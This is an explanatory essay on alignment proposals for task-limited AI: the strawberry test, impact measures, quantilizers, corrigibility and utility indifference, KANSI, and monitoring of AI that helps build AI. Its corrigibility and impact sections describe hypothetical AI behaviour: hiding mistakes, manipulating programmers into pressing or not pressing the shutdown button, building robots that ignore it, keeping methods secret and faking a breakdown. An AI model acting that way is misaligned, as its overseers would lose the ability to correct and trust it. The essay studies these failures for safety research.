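In a comment on the last day of the year, Yudkowsky (2015) agreed that the weaker claim seemed true "so long as nothing goes wrong". One possible problem is that the user's behaviour depends on what she remembers. If the pseudo-genie has made up her last 99 answers, she has not lived through the exchange and may respond differently when it finally consults her. Yudkowsky mainly doubted that the AIs people ought to build first would predict their users reliably at the moments that matter most.

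Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with the stronger claim by imagining ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, but it holds white balls. The mistake seems absurd to the person, though the guess was sensible given the AI's evidence. The barrels stand for questions about values, and more intelligence does not guarantee that an AI will answer these as a human would. He thought this was why people should stay involved.

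Small errors can also add up. Suppose a user would make some crucial remark about once in a hundred rounds of commands. In any given round, the best guess is that she won't make it, and that guess is right 99% of the time. A pseudo-genie that always makes the best guess can go through a million rounds without ever predicting the remark. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would see that the remark was overdue. That reply is fair, but it requires a better predictor than the stronger claim seemed to need.

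The low-impact genie was supposed to avoid these demands. Yudkowsky imagined that, if asked for a burrito, it would make one while disturbing as little as possible, and report any large effects it expected so that the user could check them. It would not have to predict what the user would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would sometimes avoid harmless side effects or ask pointless questions, but he thought that minimizing side effects and reporting the large ones was probably much easier to teach than avoiding whatever the user would consider harmful.

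Much of the disagreement therefore concerns what machines can learn about people, and how early. In another exchange on Arbital, a comment putting Christiano's side argues that researchers should first try to turn every safety problem into a learning problem. If users reject plans with huge side effects, for instance, the AI can learn to avoid them. Researchers could then see which parts were hard to learn and concentrate on those. The comment adds that programmers have a poor record of writing rules by hand for things machines could have learned, and that the difficulty of each part is an empirical question.

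Yudkowsky worried that nobody could settle that question in time. If simple systems learned badly, Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix them, and the world might end before it did. Yudkowsky could discount good results by saying that the tests had been too similar to the training. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel, but if AI improved as suddenly as he expected, researchers might have no chance to run the important experiments safely.

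## 2014 to 2016: the safety problems a task-limited AI still posed

A task AGI that asks before acting, disturbs little and then stops is easy to describe, but its makers would have to define each property precisely enough to build it in. Yudkowsky's best-known test of whether they could do so appears in a slightly later conversation, MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). The AI must put two strawberries on a plate without destroying the world, and the strawberries must be identical at the cellular level, though their molecules need not match. He chose this task because it raises no deep moral question and because nobody can do it with existing tools, so the AI would have to invent sophisticated biotechnology.

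Soares adds in *A central AI alignment problem* that the AI must then do nothing else, and explains what each part tests. Copying the cells shows that the AI is capable. Copying a strawberry rather than doing something else shows that people can direct it. Stopping afterwards shows that it is corrigible, or that it has learned a very delicate human idea of doing nothing.

The biotechnology needed to make a second strawberry might end the acute risk period, though the strawberry itself would not. Yudkowsky thought the task involved 90 per cent of the work of alignment, "if not 99%", which fits his earlier guesses that specifying human values was a small part of that work. An AI that cared only about the strawberries might build other superintelligences to help, prevent anyone from switching it off, and put a fortress around the plate to stop anyone from moving it.

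MIRI's second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), applied to machine learning and covered most of these dangers. It described eight open problems and set a high standard for solving them. A solution had to work for systems far more capable than those of 2016, and it could not depend on the system failing to discover some fact. Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

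Soares later used a much lower standard than the one from 2016. He thought it silly to look for provable guarantees, and he followed Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Telling the AI what to copy

Arbital calls the first problem task identification, which means pinpointing for the AI exactly what to do and what not to do. The operators might give it a camera, a set of scales and a person who presses a button when the job is done. An AI that fooled all three would get the same evidence of success as one that did the job.

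Taylor and colleagues worked through a version in which the AI has to put a sandwich in a room. Let S be a state of the world as the AI models it, and let G be a state in which people know there is a sandwich, because they put it there. A function φ reduces each state to a short list of features, and the AI's score for a state is

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

The score reaches its maximum of zero when the features match those of G, so the method depends on choosing good features. Taylor and colleagues suggested features that help predict what the AI will observe after any action it might take. A sandwich looks the same at first as a photograph of one plus a rock on the scales, but the AI would see a difference if it moved the camera.

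This fails if the AI connects its own sensors to a virtual world that always shows a sandwich, because no later observation would reveal the trick. The proposed fix is to require features that change slowly. Just before the AI enters the virtual world, it can still see the empty room, so the features of that state should be far from those of G. If the features cannot jump, they must still be far from those of G just after it enters. Taylor and colleagues thought the idea was worth exploring but had not formalised or tested it.

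The strawberry task is harder than putting a sandwich in a room because people cannot put a cell-for-cell copy of a strawberry on a plate themselves. They would have to show the AI easier examples and trust it to generalize from them correctly, or at least to detect when the examples are not enough to determine what it should do.

A well-known story in machine learning shows how that can go wrong. The US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A better system would have detected that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud and requested guidance from a person.

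In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, the learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the evidence and answers only when they all give the same answer. If one hypothesis is that the user cares about the type of tank and another is that she cares about brightness, the two give different answers for a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner asks a person. Under certain conditions, it asks only a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors.

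One of those conditions is that the list includes a correct hypothesis from the start. If "same arrangement of cells" is missing, the learner may confidently settle on "same look and taste". Efficient methods also existed only for simple kinds of hypothesis. For a variant that tolerates a missing hypothesis, the number of human answers needed may grow exponentially with the number of features, even in simple cases.

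### Drawing the boundary around a strawberry

Even an AI that knows it should make a strawberry may make a very strange one. Suppose its makers show it 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and ask for a new screwdriver. If its concept of a screwdriver is too loose, it may make a microscopic one because that takes the fewest resources. But if the concept is so tight that only the originals qualify, it will report that it cannot make any more. A conservative concept lies between these two, being fairly simple but including few things unlike the examples.

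Taylor and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. The strawberry task specifies the copy's cells but not its molecules, so the AI could deliver a copy that matches the original cell for cell but contains a poison left over from the process that grew it.

The simplest approach is to train a program, called a classifier, to tell strawberries from other objects, and then make the object it scores as most likely to be a strawberry. But a search for the highest score tends to find adversarial examples, odd objects that the classifier misclassifies as strawberries. Adding these to the training data helps, but the classifier usually still misclassifies others.

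Another approach uses two systems, one that makes strawberries and one that tries to tell them from real ones. This fails when the AI can detect differences too small for it to eliminate. In the screwdriver case, it might not have the right shade of paint. A strict critic with a good enough microscope could find something wrong with every strawberry and reject them all. Yudkowsky avoids this with the phrase "but not molecular", which sets how much difference is acceptable. The makers of a task AGI would need to find a similar tolerance for each part of a pivotal act.

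Taylor and colleagues also suggested counting only unambiguous cases as strawberries, which would make this problem depend on the previous one. They were not sure that "conservative" named a single natural idea that a mathematician could define.

### Leaving everything else alone

The AI cannot copy the strawberry without side effects. It has to get carbon and water from somewhere, use electricity and warm the room. An impact measure is supposed to penalise large side effects while allowing small, necessary ones like these.

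To measure a change, the makers have to say what the AI should compare the world with. The world as it was before the AI started is a poor baseline, because the weather changes and people die whatever the AI does, and it could improve its score by preventing these things. As Taylor and colleagues describe, Armstrong and Levinstein instead compared two forecasts in 2015. One assumes that the AI follows a plan π, and the other assumes that it follows a "null policy" ∅, such as doing nothing. If V is a summary of the world's important features, the AI could maximise

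U(π) − λ·D(V_π, V_∅)

where D measures the difference between the forecasts and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One choice for D is the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability one would have to shift to turn one forecast into the other, multiplied by how far it has to go.

Suppose V includes the number of laboratories growing artificial organs ten years from now. The AI predicts 100 if it does nothing and 5,000 if people learn how it copied the strawberry, so letting them learn this has an impact of 4,900 on this feature. If it makes the strawberry and destroys its notes, the impact is zero, so the penalty gives the AI a reason to keep its method secret. Taylor and colleagues gave a similar example of an AI that builds a house and then stops the owner from moving in, because living there would change his life.

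Using a null policy, in which the AI does nothing, as the baseline also causes problems. If the AI did nothing, its operators would notice, try to repair it and perhaps start another AI. The baseline includes these reactions, so the AI would score better if it made the strawberry and left its operators thinking that it had broken down. Yudkowsky warned in a comment on Arbital that a naive version could lead the AI to rearrange the whole universe to minimise "impact".

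Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting the effects of achieving the goal from the penalty. An AI building a house could then ignore how having the house changes the owner's life, but would still be penalized for tearing down the neighbours' houses to get bricks. However, this exemption covers some unwanted effects, such as the collapse of a badly designed house, and leaves out some acceptable ones, such as spending money on bricks. They therefore also wanted the AI to ask its operators about the effects it expected.

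This repair might be enough for the strawberry task, but it works badly for a pivotal act. Ending the danger from other AI projects would change almost everything afterwards, and nearly all of those changes would follow from achieving the goal. The exemption would therefore cover many of the effects people most need the AI to avoid. Without the exemption, the penalty would discourage the act itself.

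### Trying only as hard as necessary

An AI with a bounded task, such as painting one car pink, could still use vast resources to make success slightly more likely. Mild optimization, in which the AI stops once it has done the task well enough, is meant to prevent this.

Bostrom suggested that an AI could accept any plan that passes some threshold, without looking for the best one. Taylor and colleagues imagine such an AI that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent certainty. The first plan it thinks of might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which easily passes. Bostrom had already acknowledged this flaw.

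Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would start from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades that human investors make. It would rank these by how well they serve the goal and choose one at random from the top fraction q.

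If the trusted distribution gives an action a the probability p(a), the quantilizer gives it p(a)/q if it is among the best fraction and zero otherwise. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative and which the AI may know nothing about. The expected harm is

Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a), over the best fraction ≤ (1/q)·Σ p(a)·c(a), over all actions

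If one human action in a million is catastrophic and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of catastrophe is at most one in ten thousand. The chance is that high only if all the catastrophic actions are among the highest-scoring 1 per cent. *When to use quantilization* explains why quantilizing achieves the highest expected score of any rule that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is for a human.

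The bound is useful only if people already succeed fairly often. Suppose they succeed with probability s and cause a catastrophe with probability h. A quantilizer then succeeds with probability at most s/q and causes a catastrophe with probability at most h/q. Choosing a smaller q raises both limits by the same factor, so the guarantee is useful only when s is much larger than h.

For an ordinary job, s might be one in a hundred and h one in a million. If the AI ranks the actions correctly and q = 0.01, it succeeds every time and has at most a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe.

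Nobody has ever copied a strawberry cell by cell. Suppose one in a trillion of the plans people might write would work, and h is still one in a million. To succeed half the time, the quantilizer's q must be no more than two in a trillion. The limit on its risk is then at least 500,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

Even Soares's lower standard does not help much. Keeping the guaranteed risk to 50 per cent requires q to be at least two in a million, and the AI would then copy the strawberry at most once in two million attempts. The theorem would therefore give a quantilizer's makers no reason to trust it, but this does not show that the quantilizer would cause a catastrophe, because the harmful plans may not be the ones that look best.

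Splitting the job into steps that people do well, such as pipetting and programming, does not by itself make it safe, because the risks of the steps add up. If the AI made 10,000 choices, each with a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. A sequence of ordinary steps can also lead to an outcome that no human plan has produced. Taylor and colleagues said that the main problem was finding a distribution that was safe to sample from but whose best 1 per cent would probably solve the task.

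### The shutdown button

If the other safeguards fail, the operators will want to switch the AI off. The coffee robot had a reason to leave the switch alone when it was unsure of its goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that such uncertainty was not enough. They imagined an AI that knows it should maximise people's inner satisfaction but does not know what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The uncertainty lets the programmers correct the AI's beliefs about what satisfies people, but not their own mistake in choosing satisfaction as the goal.

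They also rejected adding penalties for deception, since an AI with a reason to deceive would look for a form of deception that the penalty did not cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. They wanted an AI that never had an incentive to deceive. A corrigible AI in their sense tolerates correction, does not manipulate its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports that they have broken, and builds only AIs that are also corrigible.

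MIRI's *New paper* (2014) had announced their results the previous October. They studied a simplified problem in which the AI takes one action, the programmers press a shutdown button or do not, and the AI takes a second action. The AI's ordinary goal is U_N, which the programmers may have got wrong, and a second goal, U_S, rewards shutting down. A combined goal U should meet five requirements:

1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
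2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to cause it.
4. It makes sure that any AI it builds, or turns itself into, also obeys the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

The obvious method is to use U_N when nobody presses the button and give a fixed reward for shutting down when somebody does. Suppose that copying the strawberry is worth 10, and that there is a 50 per cent chance that the programmers will press the button if the AI is honest. The AI could reduce that chance to 10 per cent by hiding its mistakes, or raise it to 90 per cent by alarming the programmers. Either trick wastes effort and reduces the value of the strawberry to 9.

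| Reward for shutting down | Honest | Hides mistakes | Alarms programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The AI hides its mistakes if the reward is too low and alarms the programmers if the reward is too high. It is honest when the reward is 10, but 10 becomes too low if the AI's prospects improve and too high if they get worse.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had started from a similar problem. He imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection, and observed that a very intelligent AI would simply take control of the detonator or the person. His idea was to make the AI indifferent. Soares and colleagues adapted this by adding a correction f, so that

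- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

where a₁ is the AI's first action and

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The first term adds the utility the AI would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. If a plan is worth 8 without the button and shutting down is worth 1, f is 7 and the AI expects 8 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a shutdown. It still shuts down when the button is pressed, because f is already fixed by the time it chooses its second action, so that choice can only affect U_S.

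This meets the first requirement and, on one reading, the fifth, but it fails the fourth completely. Suppose the AI writes software for laboratory robots that will grow the strawberry. Making the robots obey the button would take a little time, so the plan is worth 8 with obedient robots and 8.01 with robots that ignore the button. If somebody presses the button, U_S is 0 with the obedient robots and −1,000 with the others. But f is 8 with the obedient robots and 1,008.01 with the others, so the AI expects 8.01 from the disobedient robots whether or not anyone presses the button, and it builds those. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three conditions for a solution, one of which is that the AI wants to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself, a small case of reflective stability.

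The second and third requirements also fail, though less obviously. The AI values each plan by what it expects if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues imagined a coin flip worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the AI instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the AI values this plan at 10. It acts as though arranging to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news.

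A strawberry-copying AI would have a similar reason to rig the button to go off whenever a batch of cells died. If it could not reach the button itself, it might commit to doing something destructive after each failure so that the programmers would press it. It might also try to change programmers who were likely to shut it down after a success.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of counterfactuals might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about the robots, because the compensation that makes the AI indifferent also makes up for the damage. Armstrong's version avoids that failure, but it makes the AI act as though it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. It is also unclear what shutting down should mean for an AI halfway through a job. Stopping at once might leave a vat of engineered cells unattended, while cleaning up safely would require part of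 the AI to keep running.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposed an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would press its own shutdown button instead of doing harm, so the goal would work as a tripwire. Its operators could presumably get a strawberry from it by agreeing to press the button once it had finished. This deliberately gives up the third requirement. The AI might find it quicker to frighten its operators into shutting it down than to invent biotechnology, as in the bottom row of the table. Goldstein considers this objection and argues it is not so serious.

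The idea has some appeal for a single bounded task, because the AI wants to stop when the task is over. But the tripwire works only if shutting down is harmless and the AI can reach the button more easily than it can threaten people. The AI would also have to want everything it had built to shut down, which is the fourth requirement again.

### Knowing little about people

The behaviorist genie's limited knowledge of minds would not stop it from copying a strawberry, because that task requires a great deal of biology but no psychology. Arbital treats this limit as part of a wider problem called epistemic exclusion. Its example is an AI that never knows, or wants to know, what is in your basement, no matter what else it learns about the world.

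Arbital describes the problem but gives no formal design. Leaving psychology textbooks out of the training data would not be enough, because an AI that can invent biotechnology could probably infer a lot about people from its operators' messages. Relying on this omission would also conflict with the rule that safety must not depend on the AI failing to discover something. The AI would have to avoid learning about minds even when it had the opportunity and the knowledge would help.

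The other safeguards, by contrast, require an AI to know something about its operators' values so that it can ask good questions or report the right side effects. Two of the eight problems in Taylor and colleagues' agenda call for more of this knowledge. One is how to make an AI do what a trusted person would do after thinking it over, which may require a detailed psychological model of her. A careless definition of that goal could reward the AI for operating on her brain to learn what she would do.

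The other problem is how people can judge an AI's work when bad work is easier to produce than to detect. A program that writes novels could plagiarise one and disguise the copying, and even a reader smarter than the program might miss it. One proposal was for the AI to submit a report with each piece of work, such as a list of the books it drew on, but nobody knew what such a report should contain in general. The operators of a behaviorist genie would have the same trouble judging its plan for a strawberry, because they might be unable to follow the biotechnology even if they understood people much better than the genie did.

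### Training the safeguards in

Soares, like Yudkowsky in 2013, expects an AI's good behaviour in tests to break down after a sudden jump in ability. If he is right, developers could not avoid the need for definitions by training an AI until it behaved well. In his example, a fictional company called OpenMind trains its AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. The AI is no longer willing to be shut down once it can master subjects far outside its training, such as biotechnology.

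Soares argues that this is likely, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, but nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards those of its makers. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but once people could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms.

This is only one example, and natural selection could not foresee the problem or adjust its methods. Soares grants that human developers can do both, though he does not think existing proposals take enough advantage of this ability. He also admits that most of the advance evidence he expects is already available, so people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. Successful tests on today's models would not persuade him. But if he is wrong about the sudden change, training might produce safeguards that are good enough for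 one task, even if nobody can write down exactly what the AI has learned.

The strawberry task could also be a misleading test. An AI with decent values might object to making the strawberry and then sitting idle while people died of diseases it could cure. A pivotal act would not necessarily require an AI to be that indifferent, so developers might be able to align an AI well enough for a pivotal act even if they couldn't get one to do the strawberry task safely.

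| Problem | Proposal | Would it be enough for one bounded task? |
|---|---|---|
| Task identification | Slowly changing features; asking whenever plausible hypotheses disagree (2016) | Possibly for something people can already demonstrate; not for a new kind of object |
| Conservative concepts | Accept only unambiguous examples (2016) | Only if the AI can reliably recognise ambiguity |
| Low impact | Compare with a forecast in which the AI does nothing (2015); exempt effects of the goal (2016) | Possibly for a strawberry, with human checks; not for a pivotal act |
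| Mild optimization | Quantilizer, with expected harm at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution (2015) | Yes, if people succeed far more often than they cause catastrophes; otherwise the guarantee is empty |
| Corrigibility | Utility indifference (2015); an AI that wants to be shut down (2024) | Indifference is not enough if the AI builds other machines; the second might be, if shutting down is easier than manipulating people |
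| Limited modelling of minds | Behaviorist genie, with no formal design (2016) | Unclear, since several other safeguards require the AI to understand its operators |

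## 2015 to 2017: known algorithms and no self-improvement as a condition

A limited AI might require much less alignment work if it never improved itself. Yudkowsky called such a system KANSI, short for "known-algorithm non-self-improving".

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* uses KANSI to mean both a scenario and a kind of design. In the scenario, people build the first AI capable of a pivotal act from algorithms they understand, and it does not extensively modify itself. Its advantage over other systems might come from the size of the computer. For example, the builders might run something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's cluster, and the AI might work out how proteins fold and build nanotechnology. The builders would constantly monitor its processes and every problem it was trying to solve.

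### What the restrictions would make easier

A feature of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent, when able to change how it thinks, would choose to keep that feature. An AI that frequently rewrites itself needs every safeguard to be reflectively stable. If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of losing the rule about obeying the shutdown button, the rule has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 rewrites. If the AI never rewrites itself, the rule only has to work as its makers built it.

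A second difficulty is ontology identification, which means finding what an AI should care about in the AI's model of the world. The diamond machine faced this problem when it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. A KANSI system could also learn new physics, but its makers would have a better chance of finding the carbon atoms again because they would know how it stores what it learns, whereas a self-improving AI might replace the whole method of storage.

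Limits on what the AI can do would also be easier to enforce. If the makers of a behaviorist genie can read its representations, they can notice when it starts predicting what its operators will say. A commenter on Arbital stresses that people could monitor the AI's thoughts without first learning how to keep those thoughts readable through rounds of self-improvement.

### Calculators and other ways round the rule

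Builders who accepted these restrictions would give up whatever the AI could gain by improving itself, and nobody knew how much that was. If the gains were large and came early, a project that allowed self-improvement would reach the necessary level first, and it might be that no reasonable amount of effort or coordination could prevent this. This was one of several reasons MIRI did not restrict its research to KANSI designs.

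Builders cannot rule out self-improvement simply by intending to. Arbital compares the AI to people, who cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic well, so they invented calculators. An AI that cannot edit its own code could do something similar. Suppose it is growing a strawberry and finds its method of predicting cell growth too slow. It might write a better predictor and install it on a laboratory computer. It would not have modified itself, but part of its thinking would now happen in a program that no person had studied.

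The pressure to do this grows with the gap between how the AI thinks and how it would prefer to think. If the gap is large, people have to supervise the AI constantly, and they may still miss some cases. Yudkowsky therefore thought that reflective stability was probably worth studying even for a KANSI system, to keep the gap small. (MIRI was already working on a formal version of the problem, in which an agent has to decide whether to trust a more capable successor.)

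An AI able to improve itself might also have a reason not to. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that such an AI would have reason to fear more capable systems, including those that result from its own self-improvement, mostly for the familiar reasons that humans should fear advanced AI. This is somewhat reassuring about an AI that would have to create a new mind with its own goals, but less so about one that builds calculators, because a calculator like the cell-growth predictor has no goals that could conflict with its maker's.

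### A known algorithm can learn an unknown one

"Known algorithm" is ambiguous when a system learns. In 2017, while explaining the purpose of MIRI's theoretical research, Jessica Taylor distinguished top-level reasoning from subsystem reasoning. A system does top-level reasoning in a way its designers understand. The top level produces subsystem reasoning, which the designers by default do not understand as an algorithm.

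The designers of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo understand its tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. They also understand how the program improves by playing against itself. But a neural network suggests which moves to try, and nobody wrote the procedure it uses to choose them. That procedure may involve something like predicting the consequences of a move.

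The network gets its procedure from gradient descent, which adjusts each of its numerical weights by the rule

w_new = w_old − η·∂L/∂w

where L measures how wrong the network's answers are and η sets the size of the step. Take a network with one weight that predicts y = w·x, and show it a single example in which x is 2 and y is 6. With L = (2w − 6)², η = 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, the weight goes to 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.98. Anyone can see that the network is learning to multiply by three. With billions of weights the rule is the same, but reading the final numbers no longer tells anyone what the network has learned to do.

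Taylor thought that the tree search and the training method explained most of AlphaGo's performance. She was more worried about methods in which subsystems take over the problem-solving. For example, a program could learn to play video games by breeding strategies and keeping those that score best. The selection rule is simple, but with enough computation, most of the problem-solving would happen inside the strategies. She hoped that a task AGI could keep its subsystems too small to develop general planning on their own. This is a difficulty for KANSI, which was supposed to get its advantage from a very large cluster. The extra computation that lets people avoid self-improvement may also let the subsystems grow larger.

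One commenter on Arbital asked how to classify an agent that keeps training itself on better features. The earlier reply about monitoring had partly answered this. A neural network under gradient descent could be said to be "improving itself", but in the systems of the time this did not change the algorithm so much that people no longer understood it. In the same reply, the AI's representations were also expected to be "reasonably transparent". KANSI therefore requires people to understand much of what the network has learned, as well as the rule that trained it.

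In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński treat KANSI as an exception to their thesis that any AI powerful enough to affect human survival will have undergone strong, general optimization. They give two reasons for the thesis. The practical ways of making such an AI involve this kind of optimization, and the AI would also apply it to itself. Forbidding self-improvement removes only the second reason, because a large network that never modifies its own weights has still been optimized by training.

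### How well developers understand models in 2026

Interpretability research tries to work out what trained networks have learned. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a developer's view of how far current understanding falls short. It describes modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing a simple process, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data, and calls this process "less interpretable" than conventional software techniques. OpenAI tracks progress by log-perplexity,

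−(1/N)·Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

where a token is a word or piece of a word and p is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. Lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the recent model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5.

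The designers know this formula and the training rule exactly, but could not predict from them what the models would be able to do. The model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI says it was not clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at that level. OpenAI expects more surprises around 0.7, and expects the main methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

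In an essay, OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches some concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Even a good chain-of-thought monitor reads only what the model writes, which may leave out much of what the network computes. The essay is one company's judgement and does not measure how much of a model researchers can explain. Still, a company that understood its models in the way KANSI requires would hardly need to propose such a milestone. Today's developers know the top-level algorithm but not most of what the model has learned. MIRI's later demand for white-box understanding, meaning insight into the system's internal reasoning, addressed this gap.

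### AI that helps to build AI

The other condition, no self-improvement, has become harder to meet because companies now use AI to develop AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Typical engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity.

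Because code is only part of the work, Anthropic published a broader measure in September, again from its own data. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February, where "leading" means doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or had a greater role. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, Claude investigated how people and AI did them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The result would be too high if that model overrated the contribution of other Claude models.

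METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to researchers who remained in control. Others cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

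None of this means that Claude rewrites itself. Suppose Claude speeds up the code for a training run. Engineers accept the change, start the run, and have a new model months later. The Claude that wrote the code still has the same weights, and people had several chances to stop the process. A model that rewrote itself would change the weights or code it was running on, and could continue as the new version before anyone had looked at it. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for a third case, in which an AI designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and says this has not happened yet.

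One commenter on Arbital saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI doing AI design. The commenter argued that if people can align this year's systems, letting those systems help with next year's does not make the problem much harder, unless AI is very good at designing AI but not at aligning it. Someone replied that this exception was extremely probable and that they expected AI to help "not at all" with alignment. They cited Eurisko, an early program that managed some self-improvement but left every problem of control to its author, Douglas Lenat.

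"Not at all" now looks too strong. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The commenter had pointed out that people can test whether a new AI design works, but may need human judgement to tell whether it is aligned. The experiment shows what AI can do for alignment once someone has found a way to score the answers to a question, which nobody has yet done for many alignment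 questions.

An AI that helps build its successor can also weaken the known-algorithms condition. If AI writes most of the training code, people may understand even the top level less well. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check proposed changes for defects before they are merged.

### What a developer could still choose

A developer could still forbid a running model to alter its own weights or code and require a person to approve each training run. This would prevent direct self-modification, but not the calculator problem.

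Continuous monitoring is also possible, but people cannot do most of it at the present scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. KANSI's builders were supposed to watch everything the AI was working on. A company that wanted people to watch its agents this closely would have to run far fewer of them.

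It could also stop using AI to develop AI, but this would slow its progress. If METR's estimate is right and AI accounts for all of the acceleration, a company that went back to the old pace would lose about eleven months of progress a year to a rival that did not, and a three-month lead would disappear in less than four months. The loss would probably be somewhat smaller, since METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI, but Yudkowsky's worry that a KANSI system might not be first still applies.

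A developer cannot simply choose to have a frontier model whose learned procedures people understand. It could delay training stronger models until interpretability improves, and OpenAI proposes that companies do this together. The commenter on Arbital thought a similar plan, to coordinate on less efficient AI, was "clearly doomed" unless the world became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily dire.

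## 2013 to 2016: whether the system needed a theory of reflective stability

An AI that rewrites itself, or builds a better AI to replace it, has to judge beforehand whether the result will still pursue the same goal. Ordinary software checks can only partly establish this. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an AI general in command of a whole war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has far more freedom and may invent strategies that nobody thought to check. If an AI could judge its own changes reliably, its makers could allow them. Otherwise they would have to prevent the changes, which is difficult if the AI can build its own calculators.

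### Judging a smarter successor

Suppose the strawberry-copying AI is deciding whether to replace its program for controlling cell growth with a cleverer one. It cannot work out in advance which temperatures the new program will choose, because if it could, it would not need the new program. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff named this limit the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. Vingean reflection means reasoning about a smarter agent within this limit. The AI has to trust the new program for general reasons, such as knowing that the program picks only temperatures it predicts the cells will survive and that its predictions are usually right.

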